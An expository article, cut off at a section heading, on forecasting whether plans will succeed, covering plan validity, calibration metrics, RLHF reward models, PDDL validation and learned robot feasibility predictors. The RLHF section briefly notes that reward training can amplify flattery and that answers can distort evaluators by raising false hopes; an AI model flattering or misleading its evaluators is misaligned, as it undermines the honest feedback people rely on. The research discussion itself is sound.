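# Predicting whether a plan will succeed before anyone carries it out

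## What it means to predict whether a plan will succeed

A plan is a sequence of steps meant to take its executor from a starting situation to a goal. The executor, which carries out the steps, can be a person, a robot, a computer program or an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as web search or a code editor). Executing the plan produces a result that an observer can record. A forecast of success is a claim about that result, made before it exists and based on the plan and whatever the forecaster knows about the executor and the surroundings.

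Robot engineers, software managers and research funders have long needed to predict whether plans will succeed, because they cannot try every one. Developers of language models now have a use for such predictions too, because their models write step-by-step plans for people to follow, and they want to train the models to write plans that help. The most direct way to find out whether a plan helps is to have people follow it and record how they do, but this is slow and expensive. A critic, a learned model that scores a plan before anyone knows the result, would cost far less. Whether a critic can forecast people's results well enough to replace real execution depends first on what it forecasts.

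### Four things a forecast can be about

Suppose a guest in an unfamiliar kitchen wants a cup from a closed cupboard. The goal is to have the cup on the table, and the plan has five steps: walk to the cupboard, open the door, take the cup, carry it to the table, and put it down.

A plan is valid if it reaches its goal according to a stated model of the task. In classical planning, which goes back to the STRIPS planner of 1971, the model lists each action's preconditions (what must hold before it) and effects (what holds after it). Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, uses the example of a robot that fetches a book, and the same scheme applies to the cup. Taking the cup requires an open door and a free hand, and opening the door makes the first of these true. The plan is valid if every step's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Without the step that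 opens the door, the plan is invalid because the door is still shut when the hand reaches for the cup. Checking validity doesn't require carrying out the plan, but mistakes in the model can make the result wrong. Quartey also points out that a plan can satisfy a specification that misstates the request. If the guest wanted the blue cup and the specification accepts any cup, a valid plan may deliver the wrong one.

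Whether a plan is feasible depends on who carries it out. An adult can carry out a valid plan that is infeasible for a child who cannot reach the shelf. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that must put a pot on a particular burner. Its plan (move, pick up the pot, move, put it down) is valid as a sequence of steps, but a kettle on the burner leaves no safe place for the pot, so the robot needs a different plan that moves the kettle first. Shakey, the early robot for which STRIPS was written, didn't have this problem because every legal symbolic plan in its setting was in effect executable, according to *FFRob* (2016). This isn't guaranteed when robots handle objects in realistic settings. Robot planners often discover that a step is infeasible only when their search for a motion hits a time limit, sometimes after several minutes,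 according to *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* (Ansari, Arthi and colleagues, 2026).

A feasible plan can still fail if a door sticks or a cup slips. Success probability is the chance that carrying out the plan reaches the goal, and it depends on the executor and the range of circumstances as well as the plan. If each step of a five-step plan works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole plan works only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. According to *Task and Motion Planning for Execution in the Real* (2024), a robot can run a computed plan without checking along the way only if its model closely matches the world and its controller is accurate. Otherwise it has to check as it goes, because, in Quartey's example, a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the object is in it. The same plan is more likely to succeed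 with an executor that notices a slip and tries again.

Helpfulness is how much a plan improves the accuracy or speed of the people who follow it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured it by giving 126 people plans for multi-step arithmetic and trivia questions and recording whether each person's first answer was right and how many seconds it took. Helpfulness is relative to another plan or to no plan at all, so it can differ from the properties above. A plan that sends the guest through all twelve cupboards in order is valid, feasible and almost certain to succeed, yet the guest might have found the cup sooner alone. The invalid plan that leaves out the door may still be very helpful if it names the right cupboard, because the guest will open the door without being told, whereas a robot that follows the text literally will hit the door with its hand.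 Balepur and colleagues also found this difference when they examined 100 failed attempts with their least helpful plans, where most of the failures came from correct steps that the person or AI agent had carried out badly.

Preference, a judge's choice between two plans after reading them, is different from all four. It is the easiest signal to collect. Balepur and colleagues found that the plans people prefer are often not the ones that help them, although developers commonly treat preference as a measure of helpfulness.

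### How to score a forecaster

In the simplest test, a forecaster sees two plans and predicts which will do better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Guessing gives 50%, and a tie usually counts as half a correct answer. The measure is easy to interpret but coarse, because a choice between two nearly equal plans counts as much as a choice between a very good plan and a very bad one. Fair accuracy on pairs also does not guarantee a good ranking of many plans. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare machine-learning programs without running them. On a subset of their data, accuracy on pairs was 61%, but rankings of longer lists correlated only weakly with the true order (about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement).

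Forecasts in the form of probabilities allow finer tests. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the plans that receive a forecast of 0.8, about 80% should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to the plans that succeed than to those that fail. Its usual measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities,

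B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast for plan i and oᵢ is 1 if the plan succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better.

If six of ten plans succeed, a forecaster who gives every plan a 0.6 probability of success is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which plans are more likely to succeed. The error is 0.4 on each success and 0.6 on each failure, so the Brier score, which is the mean squared error, is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

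| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every plan | Yes | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five plans (four succeed), 0.4 for five (two succeed) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 for the six successes, 0.90 for the four failures | No | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The forecaster in the middle row is as well calibrated as the first and gets a better Brier score only by sorting the plans into a stronger and a weaker group. The forecaster in the bottom row ranks every success above every failure, but has the worst Brier score because four of the plans that failed received a forecast of 90%. That forecaster is still the best choice for someone who must pick one plan out of ten, but someone deciding whether any of the plans is worth the risk needs well-calibrated probabilities.

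Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination, because applying the same correction to every forecast can bring them into line with the observed success rate without adding any knowledge of individual plans. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to estimate the probability that a proposed software fix was correct, then asked again with an instruction to look for bugs first. The instruction lowered the estimates of GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, by nearly the same amount for fixes that worked (0.11) as for fixes that did not (0.12). The average gap between estimated and observed success shrank from 0.42 to 0.30, but discrimination did not improve (the AUROC was 0.58 before and 0.55 after). An ordinary statistical rescaling of the original estimates would have closed the gap almost entirely.

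### How a forecast enters the training of a language model

The standard method for making language models helpful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual steps, starting with a model that can already answer questions. These steps apply to plans as follows.

1. The model writes two or more plans for the same request. A person reads them and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such comparisons.
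2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to reproduce these choices. It reads a request and a plan and returns a single number, r.
3. The first model writes new plans, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring plans become more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point.

A reward model is thus a critic whose score serves as the reward in training another model. It is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers plan A to plan B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the plans' scores. A one-point lead gives a plan a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every score would change nothing. The scores therefore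 rank plans by expected preference, and no particular score means a 60% chance of success. Errors in the ranking matter more than they would in a one-off forecast, because the training in step 3 reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for long answers and flattery among the faults this process can amplify.

Nobody fetches the cup at any point in this loop. Execution feedback, the recorded result of carrying out a plan, could replace the comparisons in step 1. People would follow the plans, and a critic would learn from their results. Lambert describes a critic of this type, the outcome reward model, which learns from answers labelled right or wrong and estimates the probability that a new answer is correct. Execution could instead replace the reward model in step 3, so that every new output is tried out and the result is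 the reward. Developers already do this for mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run a program against a set of tests and return 1 if all of them pass. This second option is much more expensive, because developers must pay to execute every plan the model writes during training, whereas a critic needs only a fixed batch of executions to learn from.

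Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explore an approach between the two. They argue that an answer's helpfulness depends on its consequences, which evaluators in ordinary RLHF have to guess, and that the answer can distort this guess by raising false hopes. Their method shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge the answer. The simulation comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action.

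### Why execution is costly

The most obvious drawback of testing a plan by carrying it out is the time it takes. Zheng and colleagues cite runs of up to nine hours for a single candidate program on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Basic reinforcement learning has to wait for such results in every round, because it needs results from the latest version of the model. Carrying out a plan can also do damage. Robots can break things, and people who act on bad advice can lose money or be harmed. Liang and colleagues say they use simulation because exposing real people to real consequences is difficult, both materially and ethically.

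Paying people to carry out plans costs less than one might expect, at least for short tasks. The user study by Balepur and colleagues cost $4,000 and produced 4,388 executions, or about 91 cents each, though some participants took course credit instead of pay and no question lasted longer than three minutes. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the RLHF recipe in 2022, used about 31,000 requests in its reinforcement learning stage. One execution for each would cost some $28,000 at that rate. The cost increases with the length of the task, the number of plans per request and the number of people who must try each plan. The number of people per plan cannot be small, because a 60% success rate measured on seven people, about the study's average per plan, has a standard error of roughly 19 percentage points.

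A program can start again from a saved copy, but a person who has solved a problem with one plan already knows the answer and cannot solve it afresh with another, whatever the budget. Balepur and colleagues therefore gave each participant one of the two plans at random. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to separate the difficulty of a question with a given plan from the skill of the people who received that plan. Someone who only reads answers can compare several for the same request. The labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers per request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, whereas a person who follows a plan yields one result for one plan.

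### Where the views part

People disagree about how much prediction can reduce the need to test plans by carrying them out. Researchers in classical planning hold that a computer with a good enough model of the task can work out in advance whether a plan will succeed. Others would avoid needing a complete hand-written model by training a predictor on records of past attempts or rehearsing the plan in a simulator. Many professional project estimators trust informed human judgement, provided that past records are used to correct its habitual errors. Still others believe that only the people who follow a plan can show whether it helps. These groups disagree about whether skill at picking the better program or research plan before a trial carries over to plans for people, and whether a forecaster can know the executor as well as the plan. They also disagree about whether a critic, a model that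 scores plans, stays accurate once another model is trained to score well with it, and how many real executions developers would still need to build the critic and keep correcting it.

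## The view that success can be computed from a model of the task

Researchers in classical planning see forecasting as a fallback for when there is no good description of the task. If the description correctly lists what every action needs and what it changes, a computer can derive the result of a plan much as it derives the result of a sum. The derivation is a proof, so it provides a guarantee that a critic trained on examples does not. It requires no records of earlier attempts, has no margin of error, and works equally well for a plan unlike any tried before.

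### Checking a plan step by step

A STRIPS-style action has preconditions and two kinds of effects: add effects are the facts it makes true, and delete effects are the facts it makes false. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. If the state s contains all of an action's preconditions, the next state is

s′ = (s − delete effects) ∪ add effects,

and every other fact carries over unchanged.

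*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a packing task with four actions: open a box, grasp an item, place it in an empty box, and stack it on an item already in the box. Suppose a one-handed robot must pack a book and a vase into a box. At the start, both items are on the shelf, the hand and the box are empty, and the book is not fragile.

| Step | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
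|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the box | hand empty | box open | none |
| 2. Grasp the book | book on shelf, hand empty | holding book | book on shelf, hand empty |
| 3. Place the book | holding book, box open, box empty | book in box, book on top, hand empty | holding book, box empty |
| 4. Grasp the vase | vase on shelf, hand empty | holding vase | vase on shelf, hand empty |
| 5. Stack the vase on the book | holding vase, box open, book on top, book not fragile | vase in box, vase on top, hand empty | holding vase, book on top |

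Each precondition is either true at the start or an add effect of an earlier step, and no step in between deletes it. After step 5 both items are in the box, so the plan is valid. If we swap the book and the vase, the first four steps still work, but stacking the book on the vase requires the fact "vase not fragile", which the state does not contain. The check therefore shows that the new plan is invalid and which step fails.

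Planning researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, introduced in 1998. A domain file describes the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. VAL, a validator that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004, reads both files together with a plan and performs the check above. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) explains that if a plan breaks down, VAL reports the first step that fails and the preconditions that were missing. The check doesn't depend on where a plan comes from, so VAL can judge plans from planning software, people and language models.

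### How hard the questions are

Checking a given plan is easy when the effects of each action are certain. At each step, the computer compares the action's short list of preconditions with the current state, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan. The question therefore belongs to P, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

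Deciding whether any valid plan exists is much harder than judging a plan that already exists, which requires no search. A task with 50 facts that can each be true or false has more than 10¹⁵ possible states, and even the shortest plan may be enormously long. Moving a tower of 30 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes over a billion moves. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Planning software can still solve many practical tasks, and by 2011 it routinely produced plans with hundreds of actions.

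This advantage largely disappears when actions have uncertain effects. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), use the example of a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building a castle works with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. The plan "dig, dig, build" has a moat by its last step with probability 3/4, so its success probability is

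3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

The same model can rank alternative plans without anyone carrying them out. Digging once and building twice succeeds with probability 0.5625, even though a failed attempt to build destroys an existing moat half the time.

The sand castle has only two facts and four states, but n facts give 2ⁿ states, and a few uncertain steps can spread the probability over a vast number of them. Littman and his co-authors proved that deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete if the domain is described compactly, by facts and rules instead of a list of every state. A question in PP can be expressed as a program that flips coins as it runs, where the answer is yes if more than half of all possible sequences of flips lead the program to accept. In the better-known class NP, a single accepting sequence is enough. PP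 contains all of NP and lies within PSPACE. Most researchers believe that complete problems in these classes have no polynomial-time solution, although nobody has proved it.

*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (1997) gives a short proof that even a two-step plan can be intractable to evaluate exactly. The proof builds a plan from a logical formula with n variables. The first step sets each variable to true or false at random, and the second reaches the goal if the formula is then true. The plan succeeds with probability above one half exactly when more than half of the 2ⁿ settings satisfy the formula, and deciding whether they do is a standard PP-complete problem.

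An approximate answer takes much less computation. A computer can simulate the plan in the model 10,000 times with random outcomes and count the successes. This estimates the probability of success with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The difficulty of exact computation matters when someone needs the exact probability, or when the true value is very close to the threshold.

### When parts of the model are uncertain

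So far the model has been complete and correct. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, point out that writing one is "a laborious and error-prone task". It is feasible for NASA missions and factory floors, but in many other settings planners have to manage with less. Often the person writing the model at least knows which parts are doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues let this person list possible preconditions and possible effects, each with a probability of being real. If there are K doubtful items, there are 2ᴷ ways to complete the model, and the method assumes that one of them describes the world. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completed models in which it works:

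R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), over all completed models Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal.

Their worked example uses abstract symbols, but a locked door fits it. The plan is to swipe a key card and then ring the caretaker. The card may need activation, which it has not had, and the caretaker may or may not open the door. The published example has a third doubtful item that makes no difference to the result, so its eight completed models fall into four pairs:

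| Card needs activation | Caretaker opens the door | Result | Probability if all are equally likely | Probability if activation is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Yes | No | Fails | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | Succeeds | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No | No | Succeeds | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The robustness is 3/4 if every completed model is equally likely. If the modeller thinks the card very probably needs activation, the robustness falls to 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55, even though the plan and the door are the same.

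The calculation assumes that the executor goes to the caretaker if the card fails. If a failed step ends the attempt, as in the original STRIPS scheme, the plan works only when the card needs no activation, and the two figures become 0.5 and 0.1. The executor's response to a failed step therefore matters more here than the modeller's doubts about the card.

Uncertainty about the model also affects a forecast differently from random failure. Nguyen and colleagues describe a gripper that may have an internal fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. If it has the fault, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails, whereas a second attempt often succeeds after a random slip. A forecaster who treats the fault as a series of independent slips will overestimate the chance that a plan with many retries succeeds.

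Measuring a plan's robustness replaces a proof that it will succeed with a probability that it will. That probability is only as well calibrated as the weights given to doubts about the model, which come from the modeller's judgement unless someone has data on how often such doubts turn out to be justified.

### Language models that write the formal model

The labour of writing models has long limited this approach. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for simulated household robots, checks every action's preconditions before execution, using about 250 lines of hand-written rules for a single simulator. The check uses no language model and takes time proportional to the length of the plan, but each new domain needs new rules. Language models could remove much of this labour by translating descriptions in ordinary language into PDDL.

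How well they do so depends on how much they have to translate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on informal goals written by video game testers, and asked only for the goal in PDDL. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) asked for the whole problem file, including objects and starting facts, but supplied a correct domain file. Its system allowed up to two rounds of repair and accepted a problem file only if planning software could solve it, the resulting plan passed VAL's checks, and a language model judged that the file matched the description.

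On Planetarium, a benchmark for this kind of translation, the system accepted 58.3% of the files when GPT-4.1-mini had one worked example to follow, but only 41.7% meant the same as the reference. On harder problems with time and numbers, it accepted 73.3%, but only 6.7% of all files matched the reference exactly. The second gap overstates the errors, because a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task faithfully. The newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also produced files that were often accepted but agreed less reliably with the reference. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), also identifies specification as the bottleneck. It cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

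VAL cannot catch these errors, because it checks the plan against whatever problem file the language model has written. If the file leaves out the vase, VAL accepts a plan that packs only the book. The critic was supposed to catch such errors, but when Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 13. In the other 11, it had rejected eight faithful files and accepted three unfaithful ones.

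Testing a generated model in both directions is more informative. *SPAR* (2025), a system for drones, uses VAL to check a plan from the generated domain against a trusted domain, which exposes models that allow too much. It also runs a plan from the trusted domain on the generated one, which exposes models that allow too little. Both tests require a trusted domain, and having one removes the need for a language model to write another.

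Translating a plan into a formal model can even make a forecast worse. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used model checking, a related kind of proof in which software searches a system of states and transitions for a run that violates a stated property. Language models turned plans written in English into such systems, with the goal as a condition that must eventually hold. On the paper's benchmark, with GPT-5 as translator, the model checker gave the right verdict on 95.9% of the plans it could process, but errors in 6.9% of the translations prevented any verdict. Some translations also passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. When GPT-5 simply read the plans and judged them itself, it was right 99.6% of the time and took about a third as long.

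### Formal checks on plans written by language models

The comparison changes when a correct model is already available. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave language models 50 tasks in plain English, each with a hidden PDDL model for checking the answers. They chose older models without long reasoning, including GPT-4o, to test prompting methods designed for such models. The best combination produced valid plans for 77.5% of the solvable tasks. When the models instead acted one step at a time, and an impossible action ended the attempt, the best success rate was 40%.

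VAL showed why plans failed. Among plans written in advance, 89% of failures were due to an impossible step. In the step-by-step tests, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic, a second call to the same language model that reviewed every action before execution. Impossible actions still ended 66% of the attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic, although VAL detected all of them. The language models detected that a task had no solution in only 32 of 360 attempts. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GNNVerifier* that language models used as verifiers can accept an incorrect description of a step because it is fluent.

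Agents that work through software tools are a promising case for formal checks, because the software already defines which tools exist and what inputs they accept. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a checklist that an agent's plan must pass before the first tool call. Every tool must exist, its inputs must have the right form, stated preconditions must hold, and any value a step uses must be available by the time that step runs. A language model applies the checklist and sends faulty plans back for revision, while a separate deterministic program scores the calls the agent eventually makes.

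On 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed plans with and without this check. The check raised the share of runs in which every call was executable from 47% to 94%, but agents completed the task in 94% of runs either way. Without the check, agents made an invalid call in 106 runs but still finished the task in 88% of them. On a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, the share of fully executable runs rose from 48% to 94% with the check, while success went from 69% to 63%, a difference within the margin of error. Tests with simulated airline and retail customers showed no consistent gain from checking, possibly because the customers' replies made the plans out of date.

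Checking that every step can run therefore predicts success poorly when the executor can recover from errors. The check is still useful where a failed call costs money or changes a record that is hard to restore. It also does not show whether an action that can run is the right one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) states this limit for its deterministic verifier of agents' actions, which establishes that an action can be carried out validly and unambiguously but does not check whether the intended change is correct.

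### A validator's verdict as training reward

Like a test suite for programs, VAL can check any number of new plans with little effort. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used it to train a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first generated 40,000 solved problems from ten planning domains. After three passes through the data, a version trained only to imitate the solutions wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from these domains.

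Another version imitated the solutions for one pass, after which 51.9% of its plans were valid, and then trained for one pass with reinforcement learning. In that second pass, the language model wrote three plans for each problem, and VAL's verdict on each plan set its reward: 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a well-formed plan that missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an unmet precondition, and 0 for unreadable output. This raised the share of valid plans to 78.1%. Imitation alone reached 72.2% after three passes with the same compact way of writing plans, so VAL's verdicts were useful for training. The reinforcement learning pass also did not require a solution for every problem, but it took about five times as long as a pass of imitation because the language model had to write several plans per problem.

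The model did not improve on other kinds of task. On 500 problems from two domains absent from the training data, every version scored 0%. Its plans there mostly respected the preconditions but kept returning to earlier states or never got closer to the goal. VAL was no less accurate in the new domains, so errors in the reward do not explain the failure. The language model was small and trained on only ten domains, so the result is little evidence of what larger systems can learn. But it shows that developers cannot infer general planning skill from high scores on the kinds of task used in training, even when the reward is exact.

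### Whether the proof is only as good as the model

If the packing model omits the fact "not fragile", the plan that stacks the book on the vase becomes valid. VAL will approve it and the proof will contain no error, but the vase may break. Measuring the plan's robustness won't catch the problem, because the modeller has not marked fragility as a possible precondition. Sharma and colleagues call such gaps unknown unknowns. A robot whose model lacks a feature of the world can't distinguish situations that differ only in that feature, so it makes the same plan for them.

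Planners can answer that an incomplete model can still reliably predict failure. When a fact is missing from a model altogether, it is also missing from the preconditions, so the model becomes too permissive and never too strict. If the goal doesn't mention the missing fact and the rest of the model is right, every plan that fails in the incomplete model would also fail in the complete one. Planners can therefore safely use the incomplete model to discard bad plans before execution, but plans that succeed in it need further testing.

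Planners can also repair a model from a few observations of people at work. In an example by Sharma and colleagues, a person packs three items in eight steps, opening a second box for the last one. Under the robot's model, seven steps would have been enough, with the third item stacked on the second. If the person is competent, the model must be missing the reason for the extra step. The algorithm searches for the smallest additions that make the person's plan both valid and as short as possible, then looks for plans that work under as many of the repaired models as it can. In tests on standard planning domains from which the researchers had removed facts, this raised the success rate and made plans only slightly longer. The method assumes that people always choose the shortest plan, and it misses a gap whenever the person's plan is already valid and as short as possible under the robot's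 model. But each repair applies to all later plans that use the repaired action, and a person can read and correct it. A critic also relies on a representation of the task, but it is spread across the critic's parameters and is much harder to inspect.

This reply is strongest for machines and software, whose actions have definite preconditions, but people are harder to model. The packing model requires an empty hand to open the box, but a person holding a book can push the lid open with an elbow. A check that rejects the plan "grasp the book, open the box" would therefore discard advice that works. Valid plans can also fail because people carry out correct steps badly, as in the study by Balepur and colleagues. To predict such failures, a model would have to include what each reader knows, misreads and forgets, which PDDL domains do not.

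## The view that success can be learned from past attempts or rehearsed in simulation

A formal model of a task leaves out most of what goes wrong when a robot acts. Grippers close a few millimetres off target, camera data gives the wrong position for a block, and arms hit boxes that the model omits. Roboticists often find it easier to collect examples of such failures than to write rules for them. Many therefore hold that a computer can learn to predict success, either from records of past attempts or by rehearsing the attempt in a simulator trained on recordings. Robotics comes close to having a working precedent for a critic, since learned predictors already help determine which plans a robot tries.

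### Valid steps that no motion can carry out

Task and motion planning divides a robot's problem in two. A task planner searches for a sequence of symbolic steps, such as "pick up the green box", and a motion planner looks for arm movements that carry out each step without a collision. *Accelerating Integrated Task and Motion Planning with Neural Feasibility Checking* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to move a green box but is only allowed to grasp from above. Two taller boxes beside it leave no room for the gripper, so the robot has to move those first.

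Motion planners reach their time limits on such steps because they usually search by trying random arm positions and linking those that avoid collisions. This search can prove that a step is feasible by finding a path, but it cannot prove that no path exists. When Ansari and colleagues timed one such planner, it took 67 milliseconds on average for a grasp the arm could reach and 754 milliseconds for one it could not. Most candidate plans in a cluttered scene are infeasible, so a robot can spend most of its planning time on them.

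Xu, Ren and their co-authors trained a neural network to identify infeasible grasps in advance. It receives a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance, of the half-metre square around the object, along with the square's position relative to the robot. It returns five probabilities, one for each direction from which the gripper could approach. The researchers generated 240,000 examples in simulation, with up to four boxes in a scene, and used 90% of them for training. On the rest, the network was right 93.6% of the time. A program that always answered "infeasible" would have been right about 79% of the time, because most of the grasps were infeasible. The published error rates imply that the network rejected roughly one feasible grasp in eight.

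The network still reduced the motion planner's work. The task planner proposed a plan, the network checked each step, and the motion planner received only plans in which every step had passed. On 100 random versions of the green-box problem, the motion planner solved an average of 2 problems instead of 26, and motion planning took 63.5% less time. But in 8% of the scenes, the robot found no plan even though one existed, because the network had wrongly rejected a step.

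Ansari and colleagues extended this approach to realistic clutter in 2026. Their networks take as input a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points that a depth camera records, and predict whether an arm with seven joints can reach a given grasp. A motion planner supplied 2.7 million labels for 88 scanned everyday objects in 190 tabletop scenes. The best network, trained on 200,000 of these labels, had an AUROC of 0.996 on objects that were not in its training data. It correctly classified 98.5% of the feasible grasps and 97.1% of the infeasible ones, taking about 7 milliseconds for each. The same type of network reached an AUROC of 0.982 with 5,000 training examples.

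In a control test, a network that received the scene without the grasp had an AUROC of 0.521, close to guessing, so the good forecasts depended on the proposed action and could not have come from judging the table's clutter alone. A critic that scores plans for people needs a similar control, because it could do well across many requests just by recognising which ones are hard.

Discarding grasps with low forecast scores before planning reduced the motion planner's total time on 5,568 candidates from 5,470 to 600 seconds, but lost 7.7% of the feasible grasps. Trying every grasp, from highest score to lowest, lost none of them and reduced the average time to the first workable grasp from 820 to 201 milliseconds. Ranking is safer when finding a solution matters more than speed, because a wrong forecast only delays a good grasp.

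Accuracy fell when conditions differed from those in training. On tables that combined unfamiliar objects with unfamiliar layouts, the AUROC was 0.852, although in every test at least one of the five highest-scoring grasps was feasible. Rotating the scene and the grasp together halfway around the robot reduced the AUROC to 0.54. Once the researchers knew about this fault, they easily repaired it by turning every scene to a standard orientation before the forecast, which brought the AUROC back to 0.990.

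All these figures measure agreement with a motion planner, and no robot had to move to produce them. A grasp counts as feasible if the planner finds a path within 10,000 iterations, whether or not the object would then slip out of the gripper. Labels are therefore easy to produce, as they are in classical planning, where VAL can check the plans. Many of the network's mistakes also do little harm, because the motion planner checks whatever the network approves. Developers who want to forecast whether plans help people have no comparable program to supply labels or catch errors.

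### Learning from a robot's own attempts

In *Active Learning of Abstract Plan Feasibility*, Noseworthy, Moses and colleagues (2021) used the outcomes of real executions as labels. Their robot arm built towers from plywood blocks, some with a hidden lead ball that shifted their centre of mass. An abstract plan listed which block to place where, without the detailed movements. The researchers call a plan feasible if the motion planner finds movements for it and the robot then carries them out with the intended result, here a tower that stood after every placement. Their predictor therefore estimates the probability of success, which requires more than feasibility in the usual sense.

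Building 400 towers took 55 hours, or about eight minutes per tower, so the choice of towers mattered. The researchers trained ten neural networks from different random starting points on the same data and had the robot build towers on which the networks confidently disagreed. The score of a plan was

score = H(average forecast) − average of H(each network's forecast),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a forecast. Entropy measures uncertainty: it is 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5 and 0 for a forecast of 0 or 1.

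If five of the ten networks give a tower a 95% chance of standing and the other five give it 5%, the average forecast is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own forecast has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.71. Building the tower will show that half of the networks were badly wrong. If all ten networks give it a 50% chance, the score is 0. The forecasts may all be 50% because the result depends on tiny errors of placement, and one more attempt would do little to improve them.

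The robot can't learn from a late step in a plan if the tower collapses before reaching it. On the real arm, the researchers therefore considered only plans that added one block to a tower that had already stood. They first trained the networks on 40 simulated two-block towers, and the robot then built the ten highest-scoring towers in each round. In separate simulated tests, a selection method that allowed for the chance of an early collapse learned to build tall towers after about 200 attempts, while one that ignored this chance needed roughly 800 to do so reasonably well.

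The robot then received ten new blocks and three goals: the tallest tower, the longest overhang and the largest unsupported area. For each attempt, a program sampled random plans for five of the blocks and chose the one with the highest expected value, which is the finished tower's value multiplied by its predicted chance of standing. Noseworthy and colleagues compared the learned predictor with two hand-built ones. The first calculated from the known physics whether a tower would stand if the robot placed every block perfectly. The second shifted the blocks at random ten times, typically by about 5 millimetres, and approved a tower only if it stood every time.

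| Predictor | Tallest tower | Longest overhang | Largest unsupported area | All towers that stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics with perfect placement | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 11 of 30 |
| Physics with random placement errors | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
| Learned from 400 towers | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 27 of 30 |

The first predictor did worst because, although its physics was correct, it didn't account for the arm's placement errors. The program kept choosing towers that only just balanced, which the arm could seldom build. The learned predictor accounted for these errors after practice. But its lead over the second hand-built predictor is small enough to be due to chance, and on the third goal the hand-built predictor came closer to the best possible tower. Adding an estimate of the typical placement error to a correct model therefore did almost as well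 as 55 hours of practice. Learning from attempts has a clearer advantage where nobody has a correct model.

### Combining forecasts for single steps

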